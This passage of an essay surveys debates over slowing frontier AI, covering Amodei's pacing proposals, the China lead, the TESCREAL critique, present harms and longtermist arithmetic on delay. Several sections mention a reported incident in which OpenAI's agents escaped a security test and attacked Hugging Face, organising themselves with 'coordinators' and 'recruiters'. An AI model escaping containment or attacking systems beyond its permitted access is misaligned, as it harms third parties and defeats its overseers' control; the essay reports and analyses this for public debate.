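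Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Huamani (2026) explained in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that the evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops. Outsiders with this access can see what a company would leave out of a published safety report. Without such checks, no company could trust a rival's promise to slow down.

Other companies responded quickly, and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace, Axios reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk posted "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AGI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply from Altman, who agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Hassabis gave his support on behalf of Google DeepMind. OpenAI had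 delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards, and Altman told his staff that the company was considering slowing development, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Some critics, such as Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked why the industry should set its own pace.

Amodei's reasons for speed and for caution both concern people who are alive now or soon will be. He mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Andreessen uses deaths like these to argue against slowing down at all. Amodei accepts that people will die because of a delay but thinks a moderate delay is still worth it.

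### The limit set by China

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more than that, he argues, those projects will run the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and even if nothing goes wrong, China will be able to dominate democracies militarily.

American companies' lead over China is the buffer Amodei described in January, and once they have used it up, they must move at China's speed. Estimates of the lead in research are often only a few months, much less than the year or two he hopes to gain. His plan can provide that much time only if China also slows down or chip export controls lengthen the lead.

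*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that people should look at computing power when judging whether the United States could slow AI development and stay ahead of China. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more of the research, computing power increasingly replaces scientists' labour, so a country with nine times as much could slow down and still stay ahead. Parrack considers ways this could go wrong, for example if China pooled its computing power and American companies could not, or if the export controls failed. Another difficulty is that if the United States slowed down and then used its computing power to regain the lead quickly, it would be moving fastest when AI was most capable, which is what pacing is meant to prevent.

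Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, objects to the idea of a single lead. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he points out that one country might have the best model while the other has more robots and factories, and that a slightly better model does not by itself win a war. Like Tegmark, he objects that Amodei's argument about China assumes AI will obey whichever government owns it. Bauschard adds that a large American lead might tempt Beijing to attack Taiwan or American companies before the lead became permanent.

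### What the companies would have to do

| Demand | What it would require of the companies | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Train nothing more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Nothing specific | No restriction |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Stop trying to build superintelligence, but keep other products | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
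| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Stop frontier development and accept international monitoring of chips | No fixed date |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Admit outside evaluators and accept shared limits on speed | When safety work catches up, or the lead over China runs out |
| Bengio, October 2026 | Do without the staff who care most about safety | No formal restriction |

Yudkowsky and Soares would end the frontier companies' main business, while Amodei would let them keep training and selling new models. Admitting evaluators is the only one of his three steps a company can complete alone, and it costs little compared with delaying a product. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, asks for laws that would add compulsory risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable",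 though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that any such plan misses the point. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Amodei, he says, proposes slowing to about 50, when the driver needs to stop the car. (After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85.)

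Slowing down is a sensible response to uncertainty about AI's risks if developers can see dangers early enough to respond. Amodei believes they can, because today's models reveal so much about what goes wrong. Mowshowitz is doubtful. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with current systems, but thinks that even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate for superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and expect the lessons from weak systems to fail when they matter most.

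While going slowly, developers could collect some evidence on whether lessons from current models carry over to stronger ones. Before training a stronger model, they could use what they learned from the current one to predict how the new one will misbehave, and the embedded evaluators could record the predictions and check them afterwards. Repeatedly accurate predictions would support Amodei's belief that the lessons carry over, though they could not prove that the lessons would hold for a superintelligence. Anthropic would have a strong reason to keep its promise to stop if the predictions repeatedly failed.

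## The case that the framing hides present harms

People who want to build AI first, build it faster, slow it down or stop it mostly argue about what superintelligence would do to humanity. Many AI ethics researchers think this is the wrong argument to have. They say that AI systems already in use are hurting people, and that talk of extinction makes the people being harmed easier to ignore.

Some of these critics also claim that the pursuit of general AI grew out of a family of ideological movements with roots in eugenics. Their complaint about present harms doesn't depend on that history.

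### Seven movements in one acronym

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, says she lost her job at Google over concerns she had raised about large language models. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). When she and Émile Torres began a paper on the people behind the pursuit of general AI, they struggled to introduce those people briefly. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist, a former Extropian, a founder of longtermism and a close associate of rationalists and effective altruists. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation between the two, Torres recalls that they coined the acronym TESCREAL to save space. Their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, appeared in the journal First Monday in 2024.

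The letters stand for seven movements. The names in the table come from a digest of the paper by Globaia.

| Movement | Central idea | People the paper connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to transcend human limits | Julian Huxley, Max More, Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, with free markets leading the way | More, Bostrom, Yudkowsky |
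| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon cause a sudden break in history | Ray Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is where this matters most | Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | MacAskill, Ord |
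| Longtermism | Shaping the far future matters more than almost anything happening today | Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord, Greaves |

Gebru and Torres treat the seven ideologies as one bundle because they share members, origins and a picture of the future. Torres calls transhumanism the backbone and sees longtermism as the theory that unites the rest. Jaiswal's (2025) summary of Gebru and Torres's paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, adds two more common features, discriminatory attitudes and great influence in the technology industry. The pair say that Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz and other current or former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

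They claim that these ideologies drive the race to build general AI, even if some of the people working on it don't believe all this or haven't heard of it.

The overlap among the leading figures is easy to confirm from the Extropians' mailing list and DeepMind's early funding, but it is harder to show that the race would not have happened without them. Google and Microsoft had commercial reasons to want powerful AI, and companies in China that had no part in these circles are building similar systems.

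### The link to eugenics

Eugenicists, beginning with Francis Galton in Victorian England, wanted to improve the human stock by getting some people to have more children and preventing others from having any. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. According to Torres, eugenicists of that period began to ask why humanity should only perfect itself when it might become something better. Selective breeding takes many generations, but genetic engineering later raised the prospect of changing people within one. Gebru and Torres call this a second wave of eugenics, and they count modern transhumanism as part of it.

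Gebru had expected a loose connection between eugenics and artificial general intelligence (AGI), and was surprised by how direct it looked. Goertzel, who co-wrote the first book on AGI in 2007, wanted to create "transhuman AGI", which he saw as humanity's successor rather than its tool.

The paper also presents evidence that the old attitudes survived. In 1996 leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence on their mailing list. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk included "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people have more children, though he expected other developments to overtake the problem. Leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and IQ. The Centre for Effective Altruism once tested a system that scored people by "potential expected long-term instrumental value", or PELTIV. Carla Cremer, a former member of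 the movement, reported that someone with an IQ of 100 would lose points and work on AI earned the most.

A view's origins alone can't refute it. Galton also developed the idea of correlation, and using it doesn't discredit a medical study. The old eugenics was wrong because it involved coercion and contempt for whole groups of people, so the important question is whether those persist. Transhumanists reply that they would leave enhancement to individual choice. Torres doubts that this would last and thinks a "liberal" eugenics would restrict freedom in practice.

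The examples of contempt show that some prominent people held ugly views, but not how many people in these movements hold them now. The PELTIV score is the strongest example because an organisation tested it, though testing it is not the same as adopting it. Such attitudes may well affect whom a company hires and whose complaints it takes seriously, but they have no bearing on whether a superintelligence would obey its makers.

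### Why warnings can speed up building

Torres sorts the people in the TESCREAL bundle into accelerationists and doomers. Both imagine people becoming digital, living indefinitely and settling space. They differ mainly over how likely general AI is to kill everyone first. On DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, Torres says of effective accelerationism and effective altruism that "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical".

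Gebru describes a cycle in which someone takes fright at another company's AI and then founds a new one, as happened with OpenAI and then Anthropic. In 2023 Musk signed the letter calling for a pause and, Gebru says, announced xAI the next day. (He actually announced it in July, nearly four months later, but he had incorporated the company about two weeks before the letter came out, which suits her argument even better.)

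On this view, promises of utopia and warnings of apocalypse both attract money and talent to general AI by making it seem the most important thing in the world. Even a sincere warning can have this effect. Altman has said that Yudkowsky helped bring about OpenAI. The argument fits Yudkowsky and Soares's later demands less well, because the treaty they propose would shut down the AI companies' main line of work.

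Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols". This recommendation does not depend on their historical argument. An engineer can test a program that reads mammograms against scans with known diagnoses. No comparable test exists for a system meant to do any task, because nobody can list everything people will use it for. Developers test general models on many particular tasks, but customers keep finding other uses for them.

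Following the advice would mean giving up a lot, since many people now rely on general models for work that nobody designed a separate program to do. But a narrow system can also be a great success. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

### Crary on what longtermists leave unexamined

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, is more concerned with what longtermism's method misses than with its origins. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023) begins with effective altruists, who typically compare one kind of action with another, such as bednets with deworming pills, and measure the wellbeing each produces. Someone using this method can find the best use of $100 in a poor district without asking why the district is poor or who benefits from it staying poor. Critics had made this objection, the "institutional critique",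 for years.

Longtermists apply the same method to billions of years. Crary thinks this makes things worse, because the number of future people outweighs suffering that is happening now. She doesn't propose a better calculation, because longtermists try to judge outcomes from no particular standpoint, and she thinks nobody can recognise an injustice that way. In her view, a person has to know the history of the institutions that did the harm to understand what anti-racist or Indigenous movements are protesting.

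Crary's main example is climate change. Ord and MacAskill recommend cleaner energy, research on geoengineering and international agreements on emissions, all of which can work within present economic arrangements. They also rank climate change below AI and engineered pathogens because it is less likely to kill everyone. Crary finds this callous towards people who are already losing their homes and lives to a hotter climate, many of whom belong to groups that have long been mistreated.

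She thinks the same omission explains why rich donors like longtermism, since they can try to save the world without facing questions about how they made their money.

Crary applied this to AI companies in an April 2026 talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*. If building safe general AI is the most important project in human history, the companies doing it can present their business as philanthropy, and their energy use and underpaid workers seem minor. She quoted Musk saying his businesses "are philanthropy."

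Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer answer the institutional critique by saying that nothing stops an effective altruist from evaluating a social movement as well as a bednet. Crary replies that the abstract method rules this out, which seems too strong. Someone could study the history of the campaign against slavery and roughly estimate how much good it did. But the estimate would be far less precise than one for bednets and, as Crary says, a movement that prizes measurement will tend to favour the bednets.

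Longtermists examine some institutions. Greaves and MacAskill worry that an authoritarian government could get superintelligence first, and Amodei lists AI companies among the groups that might seize power. They say much less about who should own AI or how companies treat the people who produce its training data.

Crary also doubted that language models would become agents, which she defines as beings that can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Three months later OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, so they could do harm even if they were not agents in this demanding sense.

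### Brennan's reply

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan's essay in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, is the fullest answer to the TESCREAL thesis. Brennan concedes that the concept has a use. Yudkowsky thinks AI will kill everyone and Andreessen thinks sick people will die if it is delayed, but both take for granted that AI will decide the future and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because they all believe in elections.

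Brennan argues that it is a mistake to infer a single creed from shared assumptions in a debate. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that he has never met a cosmist. Gebru and Torres accept in principle that people in the bundle differ, so the objection applies mainly to Torres's other writing, in which, Brennan says, Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all.

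Brennan also thinks Torres takes thought experiments too literally. Yudkowsky once asked whether it would be worse for one person to suffer fifty years of torture or for an unimaginably large number of people to get a speck of dust in the eye, and he answered that the dust specks would be worse. Philosophers ask repugnant questions like this to find out where their principles break down. Brennan admits that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their conclusions, which is the source of the danger. But most of them refuse to follow an argument to atrocity, even if they can't explain exactly where they stop or why.

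Brennan argues that longtermism has little to do with how Torres and longtermists rank today's problems. Ord gives climate change about one chance in a thousand of causing human extinction. Anyone who took both that figure and the far future seriously would do more about the climate than most governments do, and Brennan suggests they would have to consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists put AI first because they think it is more likely to cause extinction. If Torres shared that belief, Torres would have reason to worry about AI too, even without counting trillions of possible future people.

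This is Brennan's best point, and it fits the arguments of Bengio, Hubinger and Amodei, none of whom bases the case on counting future lives. It doesn't address Crary's more basic objection to ranking harms by their chance of killing everyone.

Brennan criticizes Torres's alternative more sharply. Torres has called for people to slow or completely halt technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who need incubators. That is a fair question for Torres, but most critics of AI companies do not share that goal. Brennan does not discuss the charge of eugenics. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the TESCREAL account highly polemical and objects instead to its history, saying it leaves out strands of AI's past that don't fit.

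### Who the critics have in mind

The complaint about present harms reached a wide audience in June 2023, a few weeks after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the Statement on AI Risk. An editorial in Nature compared talk of AI destroying humanity to a magician's sleight of hand. It urged governments not to let such talk divert them from harms AI was already causing.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, make a similar case in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They think people who promise paradise and people who predict doom both exaggerate what the software can do. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender says the companies are telling people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and exploited labour.

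In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) lists fraud, sexual images of children, theft of artists' work and deepfakes that undermine elections as harms of AI. Gebru adds refugees whom border agencies screen with AI, and people whom the police accuse because a face recognition system misidentified them.

Some present harms fall on the workers who make AI products fit for the public. Workers in Kenya read and filtered ChatGPT's worst output. The journalist Karen Hao interviewed some of them for the Wall Street Journal, and one said that after five months of this work he had lost his family because of his mental state.

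The other story concerns a student who wrote to Gebru's institute after being falsely accused of handing in work written by ChatGPT. Teachers had begun to rely on programs that were supposed to recognise AI-written text. The student could tell the accusation was unjust without knowing how these programs work. OpenAI offered one itself, then withdrew it. Gebru remarks that the company did so quietly, though it loudly advertises what its systems can do.

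Neither harm is speculative, and a company or a school could correct each one. But that doesn't show that talk of extinction stopped anyone from correcting them. Critics have suggested at least five ways such talk might have that effect, and each needs different evidence.

### Public attention

Doom gets more clicks than a story about an unfair hiring tool. Ball complains that in September 2026 journalists were also too impressed to ask basic questions. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody asked whether he had any other evidence. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his 10% estimate, either. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for Prospect, Ball describes a television interview in which the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton called the estimate "not unreasonable".

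Ball blames this on years in which the industry has set the terms of debate and the public has learned to treat its engineers as sages. He doesn't think Coxon or Hubinger was lying.

Heavy coverage of extinction doesn't prove that it distracts from present harms, because newspapers may be printing more about AI of every kind. Researchers could count articles on deepfakes or wrongful arrests in the weeks before and after a prominent warning. They could also show some people a story about extinction and others a story about something else, then ask both groups how much they worry about discrimination by AI. Ball's explanation would gain support if the readers of the extinction story worried less, but the result would count against it if they worried just as much or more.

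### Research money and talent

Gebru says the people in the TESCREAL bundle are "preventing me from doing my job". A decade ago, researchers in her field could avoid this group, but now it funds much of the work. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, makes the same complaint, reporting that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). Its review of OpenAI and Anthropic job advertisements in August 2025 found fewer research posts on the social effects of AI than on more speculative dangers.

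*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) extends the complaint beyond safety research. It argues that the whole field's fixation on general AI makes it harder to ask which research goals are worthwhile and who should choose them.

These figures and advertisements show where money and jobs are, but whether existential risk has drawn them away from present harms depends on where they would otherwise have gone. If Open Philanthropy had not funded AI safety, it might have bought bednets or given more to pandemic research, and AI ethics might have received nothing. A fixed budget would make a better test. If a government research agency starts a programme on superintelligence without extra money, researchers can check which other programmes it cut. To measure the effect on talent, they could ask doctoral students what they had planned to study before they took a safety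 fellowship, and count how many had intended to work on bias or labour.

### What lawmakers work on

Legislators have limited time, so the more they spend on rogue superintelligence, the less they have for hiring software. Loi and colleagues describe one possible route of influence. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a technology adviser, Max Katz, in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

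Bender and Hanna were particularly dismayed by Bernie Sanders, a senator with a long record of defending workers. In December 2025 the newsletter of their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, ran an attack on an article in which he warned of existential dangers from AI. On the podcast, their guest Nathalie Maréchal said he had bought the story "hook, line, and sinker".

Katz's placement shows that people who fund work on existential risk had access to an important office. Showing that this access had an effect would require comparing what Heinrich proposed before and after the placement, or comparing him with similar senators who had no such adviser. Sanders's case is simpler to test, because the critics have a point if he stopped pressing for workers' rights once he began to worry about extinction, but not if he used the new fear as another reason to restrain the same companies.

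Some of what looks like distraction may also come from the hope of winning the race to general AI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the US government under both Biden and Trump as "chief enabler" of American companies in that race. Investment and a refusal to regulate follow more naturally from that hope than from fear of extinction.

### Who gets the blame

When OpenAI's agents got out of a security test and into Hugging Face, many reports said that they had "gone rogue". Ball thinks this description understated the company's responsibility. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The engineers could also have switched it off at any time if they had been watching.

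Ball complains that even the independent investigators wrote as if the agents were staff, with "coordinators", "recruiters" and projects of their own. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich noticed that nobody cast the company as the principal investigator, the person who answers for what happens in a laboratory. Gebru sees the same habit in talk of conscious machines. She told Time that many people want to imagine "there are no humans involved", which hides the poorly paid workers behind the software.

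An AI system can do something its makers didn't expect without making them any less responsible. If a zookeeper leaves a gate open and a tiger gets out, people may talk mostly about the tiger and still blame the zoo. So the wording of headlines can't settle whether people blame a company less when its AI is said to have escaped. Researchers could test this by describing the same incident to one group as an AI escaping and to another as a company leaving a connection open, then asking each group who should pay for the damage. It would matter even more if a company avoided a fine, or a court reduced a payment, on the grounds that nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do.

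AI safety researchers have more reason to agree with the critics about this mechanism than about any other, because a company that can blame its models has less reason to secure them.

### Justice postponed

If nearly all value lies in the far future, something will always be more urgent than today's injustice. Torres quotes Bostrom's remark that even the worst disasters of the twentieth century were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2019 that people comparing actions could often ignore the effects of the first hundred or even thousand years. Gebru says that, on this view, exploited workers and stolen art are only blips on the way to utopia.

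Loi and colleagues add a more technical objection, that expected-value calculations favour one moral theory while appearing neutral. Many people think of a right as a limit on what anyone may do to a person, however much good it would bring to others. In an expected-value calculation, violating a right is one more harm to weigh, and any finite harm looks tiny next to trillions of lives.

People can also postpone justice because they expect AI to deliver it later. Hassabis has argued that AI will help the climate far more than its energy use will harm it. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call it a "tempting plan" to make superintelligence safe and then let it solve our other problems, though they warn that some problems will arrive too early for that. Loi and colleagues ask what happens if the solutions come late, or if they provide clean energy but not the water that datacentres use. Even if AI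 eventually solves such problems, the Kenyan moderator will not regain the years he has lost with his family.

This mechanism is the hardest to check because it concerns people's reasons. The best evidence would be a record of someone with power citing the future as the reason for delaying a remedy, such as a company's emails about moderators' pay or a foundation's notes on why it closed a programme. Public remarks are weaker evidence. Gebru says that when CNN asked Hinton about her concerns, he treated them as minuscule compared with his own, but ranking her concerns below his is different from refusing to act on them. Brennan counters the charge by pointing out that large effective altruist funders still support charities for people alive now, along with charities meant to protect future generations.

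### Whether the two concerns compete

In a 2023 reply to Nature, the philosopher Huw Price and Matthew Connolly accused the journal of failing to consider the consequences of being wrong. Price had founded Cambridge's centre on existential risk with Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees. He and Connolly argued that even an unlikely danger is worth studying if everyone may die when it is ignored, because scientists lose only some time and money if it turns out not to exist.

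A one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills everyone alive today amounts to eight million expected deaths, so this argument, like Scott Alexander's, does not depend on counting future generations.

Loi and colleagues would object to the one-in-a-thousand figure. Past coin tosses show how often a coin lands heads, but there is no record of past superintelligences, so every such probability is a judgement. They think precise-looking numbers make guesses seem more authoritative than they are. That is a good reason to distrust any particular figure, including Hubinger's, but not a reason to use zero, which is also a guess.

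Price's argument justifies some research on extinction risk, but not an unlimited amount. The first few million dollars spent on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the next few million, so even someone who thinks extinction is by far the worst outcome can have good reason to spend on other things. Brennan compares this to picking the low apples from many trees instead of stripping one tree bare.

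AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, and Loi and colleagues accept that work on accountability and long-term safety could inform each other. They think that exchange fails once people treat existential risk as a higher category than everything else. They blame longtermist arithmetic, but the same problem arises without it. The 10% risk that Hubinger estimates outweighs almost any present harm even counting only people alive today, and anyone who believes that figure will find it hard to give equal time to faulty plagiarism detectors.

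Loi and colleagues also suggest that longtermists overlook slower routes to disaster. Violations of rights can weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy may be unable to cooperate with others against an existential threat. If so, some of the work longtermists neglect would serve their own aims. But this chain has many steps, and nobody has estimated how likely it is.

By September 2026 some writers on the left no longer saw a need to choose between addressing present harms and existential risk. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), in The Nation, drew two lessons from the latest reports: "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively." *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in Current Affairs, argued that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophe whether or not it causes extinction, and asked why private companies should have so much power over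 the future.

Some measures would address both present harms and existential risk. A law that made companies report incidents, admit outside inspectors and pay for the damage their systems do would help people whom AI harms now and make it harder to hide an escape like the one in July. Other measures would address only one. Better pay and counselling for moderators would not stop a swarm of agents, and a ban on superintelligence would not help a student whom a detector has wrongly flagged.

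## Whether concern for the far future favours speed or caution

Andreessen and Bostrom both hope for an enormous future, which could come late or never. People favour speed if they mainly fear delay, and caution if they mainly fear losing that future altogether. Which loss is larger depends on whose lives one counts and how much a delay would improve safety.

### *Astronomical Waste*

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what is lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If people settled it and each star supported ten billion of them, each second of delay would mean the loss of more than 10¹³ potential lives. With digital minds, the figure rises to about 10²⁹. On these numbers, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity.

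But galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to delay settlement by more than decades. Suppose the settled future would last one billion years. Extinction would lose all of it, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time:

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

Bostrom's own figure is a delay of "over 10 million years" for each percentage point. A delay of one year would have to cut the risk by only one part in a billion to be worth it. He concluded that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". (Later writers often use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, though Bostrom's title refers to the loss from delay.)

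This conclusion depends on counting people who will exist only if humanity survives. At the end of the paper, Bostrom considers only people alive today. If none of them will live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each, a loss he puts on roughly the same scale as world poverty or disease. If medicine might keep some of them alive until then, they could miss the great future either through extinction or by dying of old age first. Someone who cares only about people alive today then has to balance the two dangers, and speed becomes important.

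### The sum for people alive now

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent all these deaths, that every life counts equally, and that people not yet born don't count. A year's delay then costs 60 million lives, while extinction would cost 8 billion. The delay is worth it only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than

60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points

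(The exact figure is slightly lower, because AI would save those 60 million only if it didn't kill everyone.) This is 7.5 million times the reduction in risk that Bostrom's longtermist calculation requires. For a longtermist, a one-year pause that lowered the risk from 10% to 9.5% would be well worth the delay. Among people alive now, it would save 40 million lives on average but lose about 60 million.

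The required cut shrinks if AI would save fewer people.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |
| Half | 30 million | 0.375 |
| One in ten | 6 million | 0.075 |
| None | None | Any cut at all |

The cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay also depends on how long the people saved by AI would live. Many of those who die in a given year are old. If AI gave everyone who dies in a given year ten more years, a year's delay would lose 600 million years of life. Extinction would lose 320 billion if it took 40 years from everyone, so the required cut would be about 0.19 percentage points. If AI ended ageing, the old would have as much to gain as the young, and the required cut would return to about 0.75 points.

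A delay that doesn't lower the risk saves nobody, and it leads to deaths in every row but the last. Time helps only if researchers use it to make AI safer, and Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a month of their work reduces the risk. Gan separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which grows every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which is the same at any speed. Developers who slowed down and learned nothing would therefore increase the total risk.

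In Gan's main scenario, a company has to halve the danger almost six times to stay below a fixed monthly limit. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company puts all its computing power into safety research, so this takes at least 17 months. The probability of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, but 8% if the company does safety research first and reaches each stage of development up to a year late. That reduction is about 90 times what the calculation for people alive now requires. But Gan takes the scenario's starting figures from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. A year's delay also won't be enough if safety research is much less productive than assumed.

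### Bostrom's later work on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom returns to the interests of people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so not building it is not safe either.

His simplest model gives people 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, and live about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching at once raises life expectancy when

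(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

By the same arithmetic, AI that was certain to kill 97% of people would be an improvement as long as the other 3% lived for 1,400 years. Few people would accept that. Bostrom observes that few would take a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. When he gives less weight to extra years in an already long life, the best waiting times become somewhat longer.

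The choice between building superintelligence now and never building it is also unrealistic, since developers can wait while safety improves. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before any such adjustments.

| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
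| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate rate. If research lowers it quickly, a short wait is enough, and if research barely lowers it, waiting achieves little.

Many of these waits are probably too short even if one counts only people alive now. Bostrom turns a remaining life of 40 years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but only about 0.75% of people actually die in a year, because most deaths come late in life. Putting 0.75% into his formula lengthens the wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year from eight months to about eleven years. (The true answer would be somewhat shorter, since today's population will die at a faster rate as it ages.)

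Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly, for months or a few years, before releasing the system widely. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits the top row of the table better than the others. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

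Bostrom has not retracted *Astronomical Waste*. He deliberately left future generations out of his new paper, and *Astronomical Waste* had already said that speed matters more if future generations don't count.

### When a longtermist would want speed

If delay makes extinction even slightly less likely, concern for the far future favours caution. A longtermist who wants speed therefore has to show that delay makes the loss of that future more likely. One attempt to do so is the race argument, which holds that a pause by a careful developer lets a careless or tyrannical rival take the lead.

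Other dangers may also grow while people wait. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimates of the existential risk over the next century, which are about 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war, or together roughly 0.03 percentage points a year. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.03 points. This threshold is far higher than one part in a billion, though much lower than 0.75 points.

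On these figures, a longtermist gains nothing by waiting longer once the risk from AI has fallen to 3% and is shrinking by only 1% of its current level each year. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues more generally that standing still is not safe if dangerous technology already exists. Faster progress brings protective technology sooner, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. An earlier version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes exceptions for very bad policy and for cases where acceleration itself adds to the danger. A race in which AI companies cut corners could be such a case. The 2024 result also concerns speeding up all technology, including defences, not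 just AI. The newsletter post *AI acceleration* argues that faster may be safer, combining their model with the fear that China will get superintelligence first.

A pause could also become permanent. Bostrom's 2026 paper lists this among many ways a pause might backfire, and by his definitions a permanent pause would itself be an existential catastrophe. If a permanent ban would lose nearly everything a longtermist hopes for, a 1% chance that a pause becomes permanent would cancel out a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk. Bostrom also warns that work might move to less scrupulous developers, or that better chips and algorithms might accumulate during the pause and cause a dangerous burst of progress afterwards.

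### Whether a warning of extinction needs longtermism

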